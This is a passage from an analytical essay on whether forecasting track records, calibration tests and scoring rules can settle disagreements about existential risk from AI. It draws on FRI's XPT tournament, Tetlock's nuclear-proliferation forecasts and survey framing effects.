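Individual participants still failed to beat two rules that need no judgement, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that then didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule is hard to beat on such questions over two or three years, but it is useless for estimating existential risk because it puts every such risk at zero. The comparison is therefore no reason to replace forecasters with the no-change rule, though the questions gave them little opportunity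 to show that they can foresee change.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the medians beat forecasts of no change, and no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend. These results are mildly encouraging for the tournament's published risk estimates, which are also medians. However, taking a median only cancels errors in different directions, and most participants were wrong in the same direction on AI.

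The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
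| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

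The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Anyone who cites the AI questions as grounds for trusting specialists about AI risk should explain why expecting rapid change worked for AI but not for climate technology.

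### Whether accurate forecasters see more or less risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) would ideally judge people's views on the long-term future by their short-range accuracy. It therefore divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

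In the only tournament that lets us compare their track records, superforecasters as a group were no more accurate than experts on short-range questions, and the most accurate forecasters did not mostly give low estimates of AI risk. These results don't support the popular advice to trust superforecasters over experts because of their track record. They also give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI to the experts' 3%.

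The reverse advice is also poorly supported. AI specialists gave much higher probabilities to the AI outcomes, but four questions are very few, and because all four depended on how quickly language models would improve after the tournament, they are closer to one test than to four. Counting only the most accurate participants' forecasts would also hardly change the estimated probability of extinction.

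Forecasting skill may carry over to long-range questions even if the measured correlation is near zero. With 169 people, chance can produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also only a rough measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15.

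Skill could even carry over fully without producing a correlation between short-range accuracy and estimated risk. If the true risk is near the middle of the participants' estimates, better forecasters would give fewer very high and very low answers, but their median would be the same as everyone else's. FRI's result therefore removes a reason for preferring one side, but it does not show whether some individuals on either side have better judgement about the next century.

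### What underestimating AI progress implies about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since produced more forecasts that were too low. In late 2025, the institute asked panel members about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Before GPT-5.2, four leading models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecasts were clearly too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much too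 low.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts and superforecasters about a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. FRI reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress that the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

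Panel members do change their minds, though. FRI had them rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, closing about half the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, so the caution they showed in 2022 about AI progress may not be permanent.

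Underestimating AI progress matters because the panel thinks faster progress means more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

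Consider someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with slow progress as the only alternative. Her estimate of the risk should be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. If a run of surprising test results persuades her that rapid progress is as likely as not, her estimate should rise to 6%. That is a substantial increase but less than a doubling, whereas the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on this risk. The 2% and the 10% are opinions about what happens once AI is powerful. Test scores can show that we are heading for the rapid scenario, but we can't use them to check whether 10% is right for it.

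### Forecasts over 25 years

We can score only a few old long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded forecasting research, points out that many are too imprecise to judge true or false, and that others depend on information that is no longer reliable or available.

Tetlock happened to have some that were precise enough. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Some of the forecasters were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. The last 25-year forecasts became fully resolvable in 2022, when Tetlock and colleagues scored them. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

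| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The specialists were clearly better than the generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, even over 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did so in that time, compared with the generalists' 52%, and they gave a lower chance than the generalists did to the countries that didn't. On borders, the specialists were no more accurate. Both groups still beat a forecast of "no change" at every horizon on borders, and over 10 and 25 years on nuclear weapons. The individual forecasters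 in the XPT couldn't beat "no change" even over three years.

This is evidence against the view that long-range forecasting is impossible, but it comes from a small study. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status, so the specialists' success in spotting new nuclear powers rests on three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they admit that this tilted the test in the forecasters' favor.

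They suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering needed to build a bomb rests on firmer science than the politics of secession does. If so, asteroid specialists should have an advantage over generalists in long-range forecasts. It is much less clear that AI specialists should, at least on whether people would lose control of an AI more capable than themselves, because that question has no established science behind it.

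The 1997 group also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years:

| Group | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in nuclear proliferation | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Generalists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better over the first 25 years. They also seem to have been more consistent. If the risk stays at 5% a decade, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, which matches their forecast. At the generalists' 13% a decade, it would be 75%, far above their forecast of 42%. This check is rough because the figures are group averages and the risk may change over time. But the specialists' forecast for the century is almost the same as everyone else's, so, as in the XPT, knowing who forecast well doesn't help us choose a long-range estimate.

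The forecasters' theories of deterrence mattered far more. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was robust gave much lower chances of nuclear use, with a correlation of −0.77 for the 100-year forecasts. On average, specialists and generalists held almost identical views on deterrence. A 100-year forecast of nuclear war seems to reflect mainly the forecaster's theory of deterrence.

The specialists' better record on nuclear war also depends on the fact that none occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

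Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their curves, nuclear specialists forecasting a century ahead still beat someone who answers 50% to every question, while both groups of border forecasters fall to that level soon after 50 years. But always answering 50% is a very low standard for rare events. It scores 0.25 (lower is better), while predicting "no change" scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons over 25 years. A forecaster could beat the 50% standard a century ahead without knowing anything that would help us estimate the chance of extinction.

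### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke's method, a form of structured expert judgement developed by Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology, is meant to avoid relying on general forecasting talent. An analyst tests experts on questions from the field in which their advice is wanted. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with even odds on either side, and a high value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall in the four ranges that these numbers mark out 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose she answers *N* test questions, and the truth falls in range *i* for a share *s*ᵢ of them when the expected share is *p*ᵢ. The analyst calculates

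2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) then gives the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and that probability is her calibration score.

With 20 questions, the truth should fall outside her low-to-high range about twice. If it falls outside six times, three at each end, and the other answers divide evenly around her middle values, her calibration score is about 0.10. If it falls outside ten times, five at each end, her score is about 0.00014. The analyst multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight when the analyst combines the answers to the real questions.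 Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

Bamber and Aspinall used this method to study sea-level rise. It suits subjects like this because an analyst can test ice-sheet specialists on measurements of ice sheets, and it is reasonable to hope that a specialist who judges her uncertainty well on one question about ice sheets will do so on another. For pandemics, an analyst could ask about the spread of recent outbreaks.

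Test questions that resemble extinction are hard to think of. An analyst could ask AI specialists about computing costs or AI test scores, but their answers would show how well they understand the pace of AI development, and the argument about extinction is largely about what happens afterwards. The resolved XPT questions are similar to what such a test might contain, and accuracy on them was almost unrelated to views on risk. Weighting participants by their scores would therefore probably have changed the estimates for 2100 little. Cooke's method might still be worth using to identify specialists who are badly overconfident about their own subject.

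Questions about smaller disasters are closer to existential risk than questions about AI test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, and both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. We would learn something from the outcome about their judgement of harm from AI, which we can't learn from test scores. But a global catastrophe in FRI's sense would kill at least 800 million people, 16 million times as many as 50. Some panel members also expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take precautions before anything that large could happen. Panel members could therefore predict a smaller disaster correctly and still disagree about whether it makes a catastrophe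 more likely.

### What the 2030 questions can add

FRI expects to learn more when the next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. It can then check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the best forecasters at that range hold different views about the risks by 2100. The questions include global temperature, the share of electricity from wind and solar, the use of nuclear weapons, and the growth of the software industry.

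One short-range question sharply separates the superforecasters from the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference too small to matter much in an average over many questions. The result also depends on one philosopher's opinion. Even a clear win for the experts would mainly show, again, that they understood the pace of AI better.

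Questions that resolve in 2030 test forecasts about eight years ahead, a tenth of the time between the tournament and 2100. If accuracy persists over eight years, it will strengthen the superforecasters' argument if the accurate forecasters gave low estimates of risk, and the more worried experts' argument if they gave high ones. Another set of correlations near zero would strengthen the suspicion that forecasting records can't settle this dispute, though someone who believes in long-range skill could still blame the choice of questions.

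To keep sceptics and optimists about long-range forecasting from explaining away unwelcome results, Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two camps design a study together and state in advance how likely they think each result is. In their example, sceptics give a 10% chance that expertise has an effect larger than 0.3 standard deviations on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and optimists give it 50%. Someone who considered the two camps equally credible and then saw such an effect should put the chance that the optimists are right at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. FRI and its critics could make similar commitments now about the 2030 results.

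## Whether forecasts of rare catastrophes can be shown to be calibrated

A forecaster whose skill lasts for decades could be very good at telling 30% from 60% but still be unable to tell 1% from 0.01%. Most published estimates of extinction risk are small, and a government might reasonably act on a 1% risk and ignore a 0.01% one. So we'd like to know whether events that forecasters give a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred.

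### How many questions it takes

If *n* independent events each have probability *p*, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we set this to 5% and take logarithms, we get *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This means that if none of *n* events happens, we can be 95% confident that such events happen less often than about 3 times in *n*.

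| Frequency to rule out | Questions needed, if no event happens |
|---|---|
| 3% (XPT experts on extinction by AI) | 100 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters on extinction by AI) | about 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (superforecasters on an engineered pathogen) | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

The forecasters Tetlock asked about nuclear weapons spent about a minute on each country. At that speed, one person would need 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, to answer 3 million questions.

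These are minimum numbers, because they are only enough to show that a forecast was too high. If a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1% chance and three happen, she looks well calibrated, but the result also fits a true frequency anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Forecasts that are far too low can be detected much sooner. If she gives each of 300 events a one-in-a-million chance and even one happens, either she was very unlucky (about a 1 in 3,300 chance if her forecasts were right) or she underestimated at least some of the chances.

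How well we can test calibration depends on the number of separate events, not the number of forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how the Good Judgment Project, the team that first identified superforecasters, studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Those forecasts covered only hundreds of events. Even if there had been 500 events, all considered very unlikely, and none had happened, we could only have ruled out frequencies above 0.6%. With 38 events, the number of XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the limit would be about 8%.

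The events also have to be independent. If banks mostly fail together in a panic, asking whether each of 300 banks will fail next year is closer to asking one question than 300.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's track record can't show whether she exaggerates small risks. She may do well on everyday questions and still overestimate one-in-a-million risks by orders of magnitude.

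Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

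We can reconstruct their figures by comparing G's disadvantage with the effect of luck. Call her floor *ε*, here 0.01. When the true probability *p* is below the floor, her expected logarithmic penalty is higher than F's by about

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*.

Averaged over all values of *p* between 0 and *ε*, this is *ε*/4, or 0.0025. But only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so her average disadvantage over all questions is 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a forecaster's score on a single question at about 0.1, so chance shifts an average over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*). At a hundred million questions that is about 0.00003, roughly the size of her disadvantage. Detecting the disadvantage with confidence would take several times as many questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim only an order of magnitude. With the Brier score, her disadvantage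 is *ε*³/3, or about 0.0000003, and it would take about a trillion questions for the effect of chance to shrink to that size.

Nearly all of this luck comes from the 99% of questions on which the floor makes no difference. F's set might happen to contain more upsets than G's. If both answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on that 99% and get identical scores, whatever the outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recommends comparing forecasters directly in this way, since we never know the true probabilities and can't compare anyone's forecasts with them. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the part of the expected score that depends only on the true probabilities is the same for everyone in a tournament, so it cancels when we subtract one contestant's score from another's.

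So how many questions would F and G need if they shared them? The arithmetic below is not Narayanan and Kapoor's or any other source's, so here is each step, using the logarithmic score:

1. Take a question whose true probability *p* is below the floor. If the event doesn't happen, G's penalty is larger than F's by about *ε* − *p*. If it does happen, F's penalty is larger by ln(*ε*/*p*).
2. On average G does worse by *ε*/4 = 0.0025, as before.
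3. The average squared difference is also about *ε*/4, almost all of it from the rare cases in which the event happens. The standard deviation on one question is therefore about √0.0025 = 0.05.
4. Over *n* such questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.05/√*n*. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, the expected gap has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so 0.0025 = 1.645 × 0.05/√*n*, and *n* is about 1,080.
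5. If only one question in a hundred is of this kind, they need about 108,000 questions in all.

With the Brier score, MacKay's formula for the variance gives a requirement of about 800 questions below 1%, or 80,000 in all. Sharing the questions thus cuts the requirement about a thousandfold for the logarithmic score and more than ten-million-fold for the Brier score. The choice between the two rules, which changed the requirement by a factor of ten thousand in the original version, now hardly matters.

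Step 4 uses a normal approximation for the average difference, which is rough here because 1,080 such questions produce only five or six events. If we count the events exactly, F is ahead about 93% of the time at 1,080 questions and needs about 1,400 to reach 95%. F is nearly always ahead after the first few questions, but only because no event has happened yet. At that stage, a forecaster who always said zero would be ahead of both. By 200 questions, an event or two has usually happened, and F's chance of being ahead has fallen to about 82%.

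Narayanan and Kapoor assume that forecasters answer different questions, which is reasonable when comparing people who earned their reputations in different tournaments. MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments that ask about different events. But organisers can test whether someone exaggerates small risks by giving everyone the same questions, most of them about unlikely events.

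Larger exaggerations are also easier to detect. G's true probabilities average 0.5%, so she is typically wrong by a factor of about two. In Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, a forecaster says 1% when the truth is one in a million, and 300 questions on which nothing happens would show that her 1% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they say that we can't detect systematic overestimation of rare events empirically. We can't realistically distinguish 1 in 100,000 from one in a million, since ruling out the first would take 300,000 questions. That limit matters for asteroids, but the XPT's experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction by AI at probabilities high enough for hundreds of questions to be informative.

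The critics are still right that nobody has run such a test. No tournament described here has asked anywhere near a thousand shared questions about events with a chance below 1%.

### Whether scoring rules push estimates up

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate risks. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, so they conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range.

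The infinite penalty applies only to a forecast of exactly zero. For anything above zero we can calculate what an error costs. If the true probability is *p* and she reports *q*, her expected logarithmic penalty is higher than it need be by

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

For the Brier score the expected cost is (*p* − *q*)². Here are both costs when the true probability is 1%:

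| Forecast | Extra logarithmic penalty | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.071 | 0.0081 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.00008 |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0001 |

A forecaster who knows that a risk is about 1%, and is only deciding which way to shade her answer, has no reason to shade it upwards and only needs to avoid zero. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast ten times too high adds five times as much to her expected penalty as one ten times too low. She would have to go below about 1 in 340,000 before an underestimate added more than saying 10%. Under the Brier score, a forecast ten times too high adds a hundred times as much as one ten times too low, and even a forecast of zero adds little.

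The case is different for a forecaster whose own uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose she thinks the right figure is 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, and considers each equally plausible. Her expected score depends only on the average of the three, so she does best by reporting 3.4%, which is 34 times her middle value. If she reports the middle value, her expected logarithmic penalty is 0.086 more than it need be, while the top of her range costs her only 0.032 extra. In this example Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to aim high is better than reporting the median, though worse than reporting the mean. (With the Brier score, the median is better than the top of the range.)

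They acknowledge in a footnote that the scoring rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what we ordinarily call someone's true belief. That is doubtful for an event that either happens or doesn't. If she thinks there is one chance in three that the risk is 10%, then she thinks the event has at least a 3.3% chance of happening, and it would be odd for her to bet as if that chance were 0.1%. The mean is her probability, so she isn't exaggerating when she reports it. But it depends almost entirely on how plausible she finds the highest figure. If she lowered the weight on 10% from one third to one tenth, her forecast would fall to about 1%, and she may have very little evidence for preferring one weight to the other.

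Scoring rules cannot have had much direct effect on the XPT's published estimates for 2100. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, explained that the published results for the long-run existential questions mostly use answers that FRI did not reward. Scoring rules may still have influenced who became a superforecaster, and that selection could well have lowered the estimates.

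Scoring rules encourage honesty only if the reward is proportional to the score, but forecasters' reputations depend on rank. MacKay points out that a prize for first place encourages the people just behind the leader to gamble on bolder forecasts near the end. With rare events, the bold forecast is the very low one. If a tournament has 38 independent questions, each with a true probability of 1%, there is a 68% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% throughout beats one who correctly said 1%. If we then pick out the winners as especially good judges of small risks, we'll mostly pick people who underestimate them. Superforecasters earned their status on many questions that weren't like this, so we shouldn't assume they were selected for underestimating small risks, but their ranking doesn't rule it out.

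A scoring rule designed for rare events wouldn't help much either. MacKay describes one for an earthquake forecaster who gives a probability *q* each time. She always loses a share *q* of her pay, and loses a further −ln *q* if there is an earthquake. Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten takes away almost another tenth of her usual pay but reduces the further loss after an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. The rule is proper, but if the true probability is 1%, forecasting 10% raises her expected loss by only 0.067 and forecasting 0.1% raises it by only 0.014, nearly the same as with the logarithmic score. Earthquakes are too rare for us to find out quickly who is right under any rule.

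### What is known about forecasts below 5%

There is little data on how often events happen when forecasters call them very unlikely. One of the few figures comes from *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), which compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public who forecast on the website Good Judgment Open. Together they made 167,622 forecasts on 108 questions about subjects such as elections, economics and COVID-19. Outcomes that members of the public gave a near-zero chance (0.4% on average) happened 6.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as they expected.

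This is evidence of underestimation, but the factor of 16 is a rough estimate. Many people forecast each question, and they updated their forecasts over the months it stayed open, so a few surprising results could account for thousands of bad forecasts. Karvetski doesn't say how many separate outcomes the 6.5% is based on.

The superforecasters' forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points over the whole range from 0% to 100%, compared with 6.8 for the public. Karvetski concludes that we can take superforecasters' probabilities at face value. His white paper comes from Good Judgment Inc, which employs superforecasters to make forecasts for clients. The bigger problem is that an error of 1.4 points, though small for a forecast of 30%, is more than three times the superforecasters' whole estimate of the risk of extinction by AI. Their error at the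 bottom of the scale might be much smaller than the average, but even an error that is tiny in percentage points could put a forecast off by a factor of ten.

A larger set of questions has the same limitation. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected 3,722 resolved questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell to test whether AI could forecast. They describe the human crowd's forecasts as well calibrated, with a calibration error of 8% on the test questions, but they don't give a separate figure for forecasts below 5%. They calculated the error from groups of 50 forecasts, in which the observed frequency can only change in steps of two percentage points. If 50 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be about a 60% chance that none happened, and the group would then look the same as 50 impossible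 events.

There is some evidence that good forecasters can, to some extent, tell rarer events from less rare ones. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others, who found that geopolitical forecasts become less accurate when people have to use words, or a scale with too few categories, instead of numbers. According to Friedman, the gains in accuracy from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Presumably this is because a coarse scale treats a 1% risk and a 10% risk alike. These findings don't show that forecasters' probabilities are the right size, since someone who doubled every small probability would still put the events in the right order.

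The classic psychological evidence for overestimation is *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death kill and underestimate common ones. This finding and the seemingly contradictory Good Judgment Open result can both be true of the same person. Suppose a forecaster considers 200 events, half with a true chance of 1% and half with a true chance of 10%, and mistakes half of each group for the other. Of the 100 events she calls 1%, half really have a 10% chance, so on average 5.5% of them happen and she seems to underestimate. For the 100 events that really have a 1% chance, her average forecast is 5.5%, so she seems to overestimate. Karvetski sorted events by the forecast, while the study of causes of death sorted them by the true frequency.

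With extinction we know the forecast but not the true probability, so Karvetski's way of sorting is more useful. But it doesn't show that extinction is probably more likely than forecasters say. The forecaster's 1% was too low because many of the events she was judging had a 10% chance. If nearly all of them had been one-in-a-million events, random mistakes would have made her 1% far too high. Whether to raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk therefore depends on which kinds of risks we think it belongs with, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about which kinds those are.

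FRI does not claim to have solved the problem. Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. He called the lack of evidence on how to ask for small probabilities "a gaping hole in research" and said the tournament did not examine the answer scale, which can change the results a great deal. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better methods as one of FRI's five topics for further research.

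Karger tests people on rare events whose frequency is known. During the interview, he asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that someone in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was less than one in a million, and the answer is around 1 in 50,000, so she was at least 20 times too low. One guess proves nothing, but an experimenter can put many such questions to many people and compare different ways of asking. Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment in 2024. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger wasn't yet sure the result would hold up.

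### What a large set of rare-event questions would settle

A tournament could test calibration on rare events much better than any existing test does. It could ask about a dozen kinds of unlikely event, such as coups or large earthquakes, separately for each of some 200 countries, giving about 2,400 questions a year. Some of the events would be related, so they would count for fewer independent ones. Still, a few years of results would show whether superforecasters' and specialists' 1% forecasts each come true about 1% of the time, and perhaps whether either group can tell 1% from 0.1%. If specialists overestimated the chance of rare events in their own fields by a factor of ten, that would be a good reason to distrust their figures for extinction.

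Questions about AI progress are less useful for this purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters can't be calibrated on AGI directly, and proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with records of how well calibrated each type of forecaster is. But most milestones worth asking about have a substantial chance of being reached, so we would learn little from such tournaments about whether events that forecasters give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

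A forecaster who is well calibrated on rare events may still be unable to tell which of them are more likely. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events and three happen, she is well calibrated, but those three may have been nearly certain and the rest nearly impossible. Her forecasts may then be no more useful than forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

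The harder problem is whether good calibration on other rare events is evidence of good calibration on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on a forecaster's record in other subjects to believing an excellent election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Karger agrees that it is difficult to go from events with a known frequency to events without one, and he hopes to do it gradually. He suggests asking questions that fall between the chance that lightning kills someone this year and the chance that AI causes extinction. One example is the chance that lightning kills a random person in 50 years' time, for which past frequencies are still relevant but less so. If people's calibration got steadily worse as the past became less relevant, we would at least learn how quickly. The last step, from a weak reference class to a disputed one, would still require judgement.

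In the dispute about AI, finding enough questions may be a smaller obstacle than finding relevant ones. Suppose the XPT's experts gave 3% and its superforecasters gave 0.38% to each of 100 independent questions, and none of the events happened. The chance of that is about 5% if the experts are right and 68% if the superforecasters are. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible should then be about 93% confident in the superforecasters. A single tournament could easily ask 100 questions. But if they were about coups or bee stings, an expert worried about AI could accept the result and still reasonably say that it has no bearing on what happens when machines become more capable than people.

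## How wording, answer scales and earlier numbers move the estimates

A calibration test needs one forecast per question. If a forecaster says 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds, we have to decide which answer to score, and the same problem arises with her estimate of extinction. Such a difference can come from anchoring, in which people's estimates move toward a number they saw first, or from a framing effect, in which people's answers change when the form of a question changes but its content doesn't.

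Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen shifts their estimates. For example, people may predict a longer kitchen renovation if they are told that a neighbour's took twenty weeks than if they are told it took four. Estimates can also change with the wording of the question, which is called a framing effect. If one group is asked for the chance that the builder finishes on time and another for the chance that he finishes late, the average answers should add up to 100%, but framing could push the total to 130%.

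An earlier number can also be evidence. Someone who knows nothing about renovations, for example, should take a neighbour's kitchen into account when estimating their own. Moving an estimate towards an earlier number is a mistake only if the number is irrelevant or people move further than it justifies.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of this kind on extinction estimates appeared in a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up, FRI showed respondents from the same sample ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

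| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, the XPT's experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight on extinction by AI.

The median estimate of the risk from AI was 40% of the median estimate of total risk in the first version and 50% in the second. This compares only medians, but it suggests that respondents had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the danger and almost no view of how large the danger is.

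The second version didn't produce a sensible estimate either. Its total of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is more than ten times lower than the risk from asteroids alone. That is the best-measured risk, and Ord puts it at about one in a million per century, as do Pamlin and Armstrong. This is a reason not to treat the lower figures as what people really think once they understand small numbers.

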